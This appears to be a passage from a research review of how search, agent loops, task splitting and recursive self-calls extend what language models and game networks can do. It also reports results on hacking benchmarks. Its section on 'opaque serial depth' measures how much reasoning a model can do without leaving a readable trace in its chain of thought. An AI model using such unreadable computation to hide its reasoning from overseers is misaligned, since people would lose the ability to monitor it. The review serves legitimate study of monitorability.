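Schuurmans could check the model's response to every prompt that might arise, but a model planning a project or writing a program keeps getting new ones. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct and nothing catches mistakes, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 37%, and for 10,000 steps it is about 0.005%. A long loop therefore needs very reliable steps or some way to detect and repair errors.

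### How well models do without written reasoning

The theorems on the limits of one pass have a similar weakness, since they describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that one such theorem, published in 2024, would apply to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters only for prompts longer than 10^(10^34) tokens.

Real models run into trouble far earlier. Kurtulush tested three open-weight models on five benchmarks, once with room for a chain of thought and once with a short cap on the answer, usually 32 tokens. On two sets of mathematics problems, the chain raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. The benefit was larger for problems with more steps, as the results of the largest model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show:

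| Calculation steps in the problem | Correct without a chain | Correct with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row is based on only 14 problems, but the same model's results on the other mathematics set follow a similar pattern. The gap also remained when Kurtulush used versions of the school problems with different names and numbers, so memorized answers don't explain it. On two multiple-choice benchmarks made up mostly of factual questions, the chain added less than 5 points.

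These results are consistent with a serial bottleneck but don't prove there is one. A chain gives the model more total computation as well as more serial steps, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate their effects.

Another measurement suggests that architecture is not always what limits a model. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how many values a model can look up and add together in a single reply. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, couldn't reliably handle more than six. But adding up a list of numbers is in TC0, so in principle a network of constant depth can do it for lists of any length. These models had probably not learned to use their layers as well as the architecture allows, and further training might help them do so without adding layers.

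Performance without written reasoning is improving quickly. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated how long people need to solve the math problems on which a model has a 50% success rate without a chain of thought. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, this time was 3.5 minutes, and it had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would reach about nine minutes a year later. Repeating the problem in the prompt also helped substantially. Repetition gives the model more parallel computation but almost no more serial depth, although changing the prompt can also affect performance for other reasons.

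### Opaque serial depth

A model's serial depth is effectively unlimited if it can write without limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between points where a person can read what the model is doing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced it to measure how much reasoning a model could do without leaving a trace in its chain of thought. The figures for Gemma 3 given earlier are opaque serial depths, with every written token counted as readable. They are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function.

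Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with L layers, internal width d and text length S:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up.

With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the number of layers doubles the result, while doubling the width raises it only to 5,160. They found that the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years and that no open-weight model with a readable chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that GPT-6 Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's.

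If Anthropic's models have also gained layers only slowly, most of the rapid improvement without written reasoning must come from better use of each layer. Depth would then be a poor predictor of what a model can do in one pass, even though it limits how many serial steps the pass can contain.

Ordinary fine-tuning and distillation don't add operations between one written token and the next, so they don't change this measure, but changes to the architecture can. Some models use latent reasoning, which feeds their internal numbers straight back into the first layer instead of writing tokens. A thousand such steps would multiply the 4,920 in the example by a thousand. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, and gains depth with every loop. Anyone with the weights of an open model can try to add either kind of loop, though the model would normally need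 more training to use it.

The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts a block of text and refines it over several rounds, passes information from each round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret that information, and at 1.1 times if they can.

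## Experiments in board games: adding search to a fixed network

Board games provide the cleanest evidence on whether outsiders can remove a built-in compute limit, because a researcher can play the same trained network with and without search and measure the difference in strength. Search made the network stronger in every such experiment described here, in two cases by more than 1,500 Elo points. Training a network on the results of the search then gives it part of that gain in a single forward pass, without search.

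### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Most of these experiments use Monte Carlo tree search. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) traces it to early Go programs that had no way of judging an unfinished position. They repeatedly played random moves to the end of the game and averaged the results. Bouzy and Helmstetter showed in 2003 that a program could play fairly reasonable Go this way. The breakthrough came in 2006, when programmers combined the random games with a search tree.

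AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, replaced the random games with a neural network's estimate of who is winning. Its search repeats the cycle described earlier for AlphaZero. It selects a line of moves, expands the tree by the new position at the end of that line, evaluates the position with the network, and backs up the estimate along the line. Authors call one such cycle a visit, a search or a simulation. The estimate changes sign at each turn as it is backed up, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other. A move's Q is the average of all the estimates backed up through it.

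Search can expose a tempting mistake, like the pawn-winning move in the earlier example. It can also find a good move that the network ranks too low. Suppose that the program selects moves by Braun's formula, Q + 1.5 × P × √N / (1 + n), and that the network gives a safe move a probability of 0.8 and a piece sacrifice 0.2. Q starts at 0 for both moves, and every estimate after the safe move is 0.1. The first four visits go to the safe move. The formula then gives 0.58 for the safe move and 0.60 for the sacrifice, so the fifth visit goes to the sacrifice. The network's estimate there is −0.1, and the next eight visits go to the safe move.

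The sum for the sacrifice keeps growing with √N, and on the fourteenth visit it leads again, by 0.44 to 0.43. The search now looks one move further, past the opponent's capture, and the network's estimate is 0.8. If every later estimate on that line is also 0.8, the sacrifice gets 84 of the first 100 visits and the program plays it. The network still ranks the safe move first in the original position. For the search to choose the sacrifice, the network only had to give it some probability and evaluate a later position correctly.

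An outsider may not need the network's estimate of who is winning. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, worked with Hex, a game where two players place stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. One of their programs used a network only to suggest moves and still judged positions by random play. It won 97% of its games against the same search without a network. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

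### One network with and without search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports how search affected the rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in a tournament among Go programs. The network alone, playing its most probable move each turn, was rated 3,055. With search and five seconds per move, the rating was 5,185. For comparison, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144, and the one that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, was rated 3,739.

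Measuring how the gain depends on the amount of search takes more than two search budgets. Braun tested five, using a chess network with 6.32 million parameters. Training it took 2.5 days on a machine with eight consumer graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. At each budget, the network played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed amount of search. The matches used 50 openings, each played once with each colour.

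Braun converted the scores into ratings with the Elo formula. Without search, for example, the network scored 44% against a version of Stockfish rated 1,700, which gives a rating of 1,700 + 400 × log₁₀(0.44/0.56) = 1,658.

| Searches per move | Rating | 95% interval | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | 1,608–1,710 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 2,400–2,512 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 2,875–2,977 | 469 |
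| 10,000 | 3,114 | 3,065–3,163 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 3,206–3,297 | 137 |

The total gain is 1,593 points, half of it from the first 100 searches. Each further tenfold increase adds less than the one before. The last increase still adds 137 points, which gives an expected score of about 69% against the same network with a tenth of the search. Braun estimates that 100,000 searches take less than five seconds on one consumer graphics card.

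These ratings are less exact than the intervals suggest, because the intervals leave out any error in the published calibration of Stockfish. Braun played two versions of Stockfish at each budget and used the one that gave the closer match. The ratings calculated from the two opponents differ by 128 points at 100 searches, but by only 4 at 100,000. To save time, the search explored 4 and 16 lines at once at the two largest budgets, so it chose each line without the results of the others. In a separate test at 1,000 searches, exploring 16 lines at once lowered the rating by about 45 points. The last two ratings may therefore slightly understate what the search could do.

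Ruoss and colleagues included two other chess programs in their tournament, each in three versions. One version plays the network's most probable move, one chooses moves using only the network's estimate of who is winning, and one uses tree search with 400 simulations.

| Program | Most probable move | Value estimate only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
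| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search adds 693 and 566 points over playing the most probable move. So the effect isn't limited to Braun's small network, which started from a lower level.

All these networks learned from games played with search, for use in search. A budget-specific model trained for a single pass might benefit less.

### Networks trained to play without search

Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformers are models of this kind. The largest has 270 million parameters and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference: people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

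The transformer also had help from Stockfish, because in overwhelmingly winning positions it tended to play aimlessly instead of finishing the game. When its five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, the surrounding software checked this with Stockfish and played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest.

Even with 15 billion training examples, the network played worse than Stockfish, the engine that had labelled them. Stockfish was rated 2,711 in the tournament with 50 milliseconds per move. Adding layers helped only up to a point. Among small versions with equal numbers of parameters, the one with 8 layers solved 79.5% of puzzles, the one with 16 solved 81.3% and the one with 32 solved 79.5%.

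Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, examined BT4, the 15-layer Leela network introduced at the start. They call it the strongest network of its kind and cite a rating of 2,374 without search, taken from earlier work. They avoid the label "grandmaster" because the evidence for it comes from online blitz and games between programs. Nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

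BT4 learned to reproduce the visit counts of a tree search, so each pass approximates what a search would recommend. The approximation gets worse as the winning line gets longer. Miłosz and colleagues gave BT4 positions with a forced checkmate and counted one as solved only if every move kept the forced mate.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved in single passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
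| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

A limit on serial computation would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary mistakes that accumulate. A player who found each correct move 90% of the time would also solve about 59% of five-move problems. The way BT4 fails matters more to an outsider. In 71% of its failures, the correct move was its second choice, and a search would normally try that move early and see where it leads.

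Fine-tuning the network for single-pass play achieved much less than search usually does. After about 2,000 training steps of self-play, the best versions solved about 81% of the four-move problems, up from 77%, but gained at most about 17 rating points. Fine-tuning on puzzles alone raised accuracy on a large puzzle collection from 93.9% to 96.8% but made the network 258 points weaker in actual games, so puzzle accuracy alone would have been a misleading measure of its playing strength.

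### Search around a language model

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tested search on a model that had learned from labelled positions instead of its own searches. The model has 2.7 billion parameters and the architecture of Google's Gemini language models, but they trained it only on text about board games, and it can't hold a conversation. In a single call, it can work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning with each. The estimates in its chess training data came from Stockfish.

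| Simulations per move | Chess rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

The 286-point gain is much smaller than Braun's, probably in part because the model plays so well without search. It also already uses many passes to write out an estimate for every legal move before choosing one. The absolute ratings may be misleading because they come from a blitz chess scale, and the version with search is too slow to play blitz.

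Here the search relied on the model itself for the legal moves, the next position and the result of the game, whereas the other chess experiments used exact software for the rules. The model's best move was legal in 99.9% of puzzle positions and in 99.6% of randomly generated positions unlike any in normal play. If a reply didn't fit the expected format, the software gave it a value of minus infinity so that the search would avoid it. A scaffold can therefore do without a separate simulator if the model has learned the rules almost perfectly.

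Schultz and colleagues also moved the search into the model by fine-tuning it on search trees written out as text, so it could analyse several lines and choose a move within one call. In one position, the model first gave the highest value to a move that didn't win. After writing out its three best lines one step further, it switched to the only winning move. The model played better when the written search was longer. This version needs no outer loop, but it still gets its extra computation by generating more tokens.

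An outsider can also attach a search designed for a different kind of network. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of this in 9×9 Go. The search came from a program whose networks estimate the value of a whole position, but the tested networks estimated the value of each move. The researchers calculated the missing position values from the networks' outputs, and the win rate rose as they added simulations.

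### Trading training compute for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) estimated how much search can make up for less training in the game Hex. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes and saved copies of them at many stages of training. On the 9×9 board, Jones tested copies with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. With ten times as much training compute, a network could play equally well with about 15 times less search, down to the minimum of a single position.

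For example, if a network needs a tree of 150 positions to reach a certain rating, one with ten times the training compute would need only about 10. An outsider with a finished network can therefore match the rating its developer would have reached with ten times as much training by using 15 times as much compute on each move.

The developer trains the network once, but an outsider who adds search has to run it on every move. Jones points out that search only has to improve the answer for one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them. Search therefore takes less compute than training for someone who needs a few very good answers, but a lot for someone who needs millions.

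The exchange has limits, because each saved network's rating follows an S-shaped curve as the search grows and eventually levels off. Ratings in Hex on a small board also have a ceiling, which the best networks reached by matching a program that plays perfectly. Jones's networks had at most eight layers, and the ratio of 15 to 10 may not hold in other games or for much larger models.

### Expert iteration

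Search improves one answer at a time and leaves the network as it was. Expert iteration makes the improvement permanent. In Anthony and colleagues' version, the loop has four steps:

1. The current network plays games against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. A tree search guided by that network works out good moves for each position.
3. A new network trains to predict the search's preferences from the position alone.
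4. The search uses the new network as its guide, and the loop starts again.

The experiments began with a search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move, guided only by random play. A network was then trained on about 400,000 of the search's decisions. The network, choosing each move in a single pass without search, won 87 of 162 games against the original search, so the two were about equally strong.

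The search became much stronger when this network guided it, and could then be used to train the next network. Later networks comfortably beat earlier versions of the full search. The final program, with search, won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 simulations per move. Versions of MoHex had dominated computer Hex tournaments.

The training target also affects the network's strength. A network can learn only which move the search chose, or it can learn what share of the visits each move received. In the Hex experiments, both networks predicted the chosen move about equally often, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 points stronger. The shares show which alternatives were nearly as good, so the network can concentrate on decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

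AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently, learned in much the same way. Silver and colleagues call its search a "policy improvement operator" because it usually picks stronger moves than the network does alone. The final version trained on 29 million games over about 40 days. Training moved a great deal of skill into the network's single forward pass, but the network was still 2,130 Elo points weaker without search than with it.

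The loop improves the network only as long as the search makes better choices than the network and the next network can learn those choices. Improvement slowed near the end of Braun's run. During a late 9.2-hour continuation, the average rating at 64 searches per move rose by only 3 points from the first half to the second. Braun suggests that further progress would need changes such as a larger network or deeper search during training.

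### Distilled students

Braun also distilled the results of the search into a student with about 470,000 parameters, 13.4 times fewer than its teacher. The student trained on 20 million positions saved from self-play. With 10,000 searches per move, the student was rated 2,697 and the teacher 3,114. With 100,000, the student was rated 2,873 and the teacher 3,251. The student's rating also rose with more search, but it needed more than 100,000 searches per move to match the teacher's rating with 1,000.

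A small student runs faster than its teacher, so it can search more in the same time, but the gain is smaller than its size suggests. Braun tested a similar student against a teacher that used 64 searches per move. The student could do 186 searches in the same time but was still 166 points weaker. It needed 850 searches per move to match the teacher.

Student models can also outplay the people whose games they learned from, without any search. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers to continue written records of chess games from Lichess. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The first two models reached a rating of about 1,500, but the third did no better than the strongest players in its training data.

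The effect depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choices. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts the players in the data would. Close to 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest are split evenly among four mistakes. A model that imitates these players perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost every time at a temperature near 0.

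Lowering the temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealized setting, a model that imitates the players perfectly at temperature 1 can't do better than the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. A majority vote can do better if the players make different mistakes, but it repeats any mistake that most of them make. This may explain the third model's result, since the games by players rated up to 1,500 had less variety in their moves.

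In the games Zhang and colleagues analysed, the low temperature raised the average chance of winning after a move by about 2 percentage points, mostly through large improvements in a few positions. They stress that the method removes errors, and that they haven't shown that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. The result means that a distilled student can become more skilled than any of its individual teachers, but it gives much less reason to expect the student to acquire abilities that none of them has.

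### What makes games favourable

Chess, Go and Hex have exact rules, so software can work out the position after any move without error, using little compute. A search can try thousands of bad moves on a copy of the board without affecting the real game. Anthony and colleagues chose Hex partly because its simple rules make it quick to simulate. Outside games, trying an action may cost money or be impossible to undo, and a model that predicts its effects may be wrong.

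Games also end with a clear result. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that finding good moves can take a lot of computation, while checking whether someone has won is trivial. A search can use this check to identify which lines of play succeed, and expert iteration can use it to get correct training labels without human effort.

Even in chess, training can go wrong when that result is missing. An earlier version of Braun's system stopped long games at a move limit and labelled them with an estimate from a shallow search. It also left late positions out of the main training data to save computation. The network therefore got little practice at finishing won games, so more games reached the limit and received unreliable labels, which weakened the network further. At worst, about 30% of games reached the limit and more than a third of new training positions had these labels.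 The network recovered after Braun restored the endgame positions, searched the final positions properly and changed several other settings.

Schultz and colleagues showed that a model can replace the simulator, but they trained theirs on many games that existing engines had labelled. They don't say how to score unfinished work in a general conversation, where no rule decides who has won. Without such a rule, search with language models often has to rely on imperfect substitutes for a game's result.

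## Experiments with language models: bigger budgets, agent loops and task splitting

Scaffolding can greatly improve a language model's performance, though less reliably than search improves a chess network's play. It works best when a program can check each step, when the task divides into parts small enough for single model calls, and when repeated attempts fail independently. Without these conditions, much of the extra computation may be wasted. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that gains from extra computation at inference time depend on the task and on the method of search or verification.

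### Budgets of millions of tokens

Most published tests of language models allow far fewer tokens than a determined outsider could pay for. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the token budget affects results across 12 models and seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per run. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

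The main experiment tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and HealthBench (medical conversations, with grading criteria written by doctors). The data for the other two benchmarks and the remaining models came from earlier tests on hacking tasks.

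Each model ran in an agent loop, a scaffold that calls the model again and again so that it can reason, use a tool, read the result and continue. The scaffold extended the model's work in three ways:

1. It allowed far more tokens per run than most published tests do.
2. When the text grew beyond 130,000 tokens, it replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. This is called context compaction, and it let runs of many millions of tokens continue with context windows as small as 200,000.
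3. It let the model submit up to 999 answers to the same task.

A single call could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens, so a model could use the larger budgets only through the loop. The tokens it read also counted toward the budget, so a model that made 100 calls and read 100,000 tokens in each would use about 10 million.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in published tests | Budget in this study | Average gain in points |
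|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The results behind the two large averages vary widely, with a spread of about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. The rows are also hard to compare because the budgets grew by such different amounts. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold, while the budget for SWE-Bench Pro less than doubled because published tests already allow a lot of computation there. HealthBench is the clearest case of a task where longer runs don't help, with a gain of only a third of a point from a more than 600-fold increase in budget.

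McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether performance was still rising at the largest budget they tried. They counted it as flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. All ten models that attempted a set of 71 hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

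The seventh benchmark, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off and seems to have been unable to get further. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had also levelled off, probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

Newer models usually performed better with a large budget. The reported rank correlations show that the newer model did better at the largest budget in 14 of the 15 possible pairs of models on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and in 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench it did better in 8, about what chance would produce. On both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the newer model's success rate also rose faster with each tenfold increase in tokens in 12 of the 15 pairs.

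Most of the improvement between generations came from solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. Token savings appeared on only four of the six benchmarks in that analysis. The FrontierMath results rest on only 12 public problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data, but the hacking exercises show the same pattern across more tasks and models. A scaffold that adds little to one model may therefore add much more to its successor, so a limit found by testing one model may not last.

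These results all come from one simple scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues describe them as a conservative lower bound because they left out more elaborate methods, such as search guided by a verifier. Every run in the main experiment used compaction, so the experiment can't show how much the summaries contributed.

### Second tries, with and without feedback

Part of the benefit came from letting the model submit more than one answer. Between the first submission and the last useful one, the success rate rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

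In half the runs, the scaffold gave the model feedback on each answer: whether it was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other half, the scaffold only confirmed that the answer had been saved. Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model with feedback could have solved by trying each option. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

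An outsider without a good verifier may not be able to reproduce these gains. Even in runs without feedback, the binary benchmarks counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, but a user with 12 different answers would have to pick one. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

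Many runs ended long before the tokens ran out, because the model had stopped producing new answers. The scaffold stopped a run when a second model judged that at least three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. Without feedback, this rule ended more than 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third of runs used up their token budget.

Starting a task over can help. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten independent runs with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

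| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

HealthBench has no right or wrong answers, so a score above the median counts as solved here. On average, ten runs did better than one on every benchmark, but on the last three they only overtook the single run near the top of the tested range, at 5 to 30 million tokens. With smaller budgets, the tenth that each run received was too little to make progress. The advantage was also smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

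### A doubled budget with almost no effect

A model can use up its whole budget even when something else is limiting its performance. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example from a joint project of government testing bodies. Three of these bodies tested two openly released models, called Model E and Model F, on two hacking benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 difficult, professional-level tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones.

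With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, yet doubling the limit to 5 million produced almost no further successes. The testers also worked out how many tasks the models would have solved with smaller limits by counting only the successes that fit within each limit. By this measure, both models reached diminishing returns before one million tokens.

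Model E used much of its extra computation repeating itself. On Intercode, it almost always scored low on tasks where it made many tool calls but few different ones. Model F, by contrast, gave up in about 40% of its failed runs with the standard prompt, often with most of its tokens unused.

These results are compatible with those of McFadyen and colleagues, who found all ten of their models still improving at 50 million tokens on another set of hacking exercises. The two studies tested different models, and the largest gains in McFadyen's study came from increases much larger than a doubling. Faults in the test environment may also have hidden some ability, since a keyword search found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models might make better use of a higher limit.

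An outsider who runs a model in a loop only gets more of what the model already does on each call. If the model keeps trying the same unpromising approach, more calls will just repeat it, and the scaffold would have to supply something else, such as a better division of the task.

### A million steps without an error

Dividing a task finely enough can make up for an unreliable model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In a 2025 test they cite, leading reasoning models could usually write out the whole solution for five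 or six disks, but with more disks their success rate soon fell to zero.

Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the scaffold passed both to the next call. Because no call needed the full history of the game, longer games did not take up more of the context window.

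Separate calls don't stop errors from accumulating over a long loop, so the scaffold sampled the model several times for each move and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other.

The success rate of this procedure has a simple formula. Let p be the chance that a vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree on the same wrong move. Suppose the right move wins after w wrong votes. It must then have w + k right ones, so this sequence of votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong move wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair of sequences, so it is also the ratio between the total chances of a right and a wrong decision. Since the two chances add up to 1, the chance of a right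 decision is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For s steps with independent errors, the chance that every decision is right is this number to the power s.

At 99% accuracy, p/(1 − p) is 99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision per step | Average votes per step | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
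| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.0 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.1 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

Raising the lead from 3 to 4 takes about a third more computation, and success goes from unlikely to nearly certain. A lead of 5 would give the same 99% chance of success for a hundred million steps. In general, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

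This only works if the pieces are small. If a model with 99% accuracy per step had to produce 100 moves in each call, it would get all of them right in only 37% of calls. With 1,000 moves, that would fall to about 0.004%, and the scaffold would need an enormous number of calls to collect enough votes for the right answer. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the model would need about 2.7 times as much computation with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

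The full run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without trained reasoning, and required a lead of 3 votes. The model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand when its replies were short, but about one in ten when they exceeded 700 tokens. The scaffold discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or didn't fit the required format, then queried the model again. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Larger reasoning models were not worth their higher price, because a cheap model with a few more votes was as reliable.

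The errors weren't fully independent. No step went wrong both times in two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, but over the whole task, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted replies prevented some of these repeated errors.

A few hard steps can matter more than average accuracy. If the model chose the same wrong move 60% of the time at one step, voting until one move led by 3 would give the right move only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead would lower that chance further. One such step would probably ruin a million-step run, however reliable the other steps were. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one unlucky wording doesn't affect every vote.

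A short ordinary program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a known plan over many steps, and they put the plan that models most often propose into the prompt. They leave open how to find a suitable way to split a task automatically, and whether some important tasks can't be suitably split at all. In preliminary experiments, models proposed ways to split a task and voted on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

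### Models that call themselves

A model can also divide a task by writing the scaffold itself as it works. The theorem on recursive models described earlier shows how much a model could gain from calling itself if it made the right calls. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, had existing models call themselves to handle inputs far longer than their context windows.

Their scaffold stores the user's text in a Python programming environment instead of passing it directly to the model. It gives the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and, if necessary, sends each piece to another model call with a question about it. The code can do this in a loop, so a few lines can start thousands of calls. The results of these calls stay in the environment, and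 the model sees only short extracts. The final answer can be longer than the model could write in one call.

The recursion depth sets how many levels of model calls are allowed. At depth 0, the model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can send pieces to ordinary models. At greater depths, the called models get their own programming environments and can make further calls. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens, and mostly used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the inner calls. The scores are percentages.

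| Task | Tokens of input | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Questions about program code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Finding matching pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

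On the first task, the input is more than twenty times as long as the context window, so GPT-5 alone can't read it. Most of the gain appears at depth 0, without any inner calls. OpenCode, a coding agent, did slightly better still, with 94%, when it had the documents in a file. On this task, models get round the memory limit mainly by searching a text stored outside them. A question at depth 1 cost 99 cents on average, less than the estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for having GPT-5-mini read all the documents.

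Inner calls matter more when the answer depends on almost every line. The last two inputs fit comfortably in the context window, but a question about pairs of entries requires far more comparisons than there are entries. Code can organize the comparisons, while the inner calls classify each line by type, which keyword search does badly.

Deeper recursion helped GPT-5 but had mixed results for the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder. From depth 1 to depth 3, Qwen3-Coder's score on the documents rose from 44.7% to 68.7%, but it fell from 56% to 44% on program code and from 48% to 32% on counting entries. Its code contained many syntax errors, and each inner model could add more as recursion deepened. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, used the scaffold poorly until Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it to do so.

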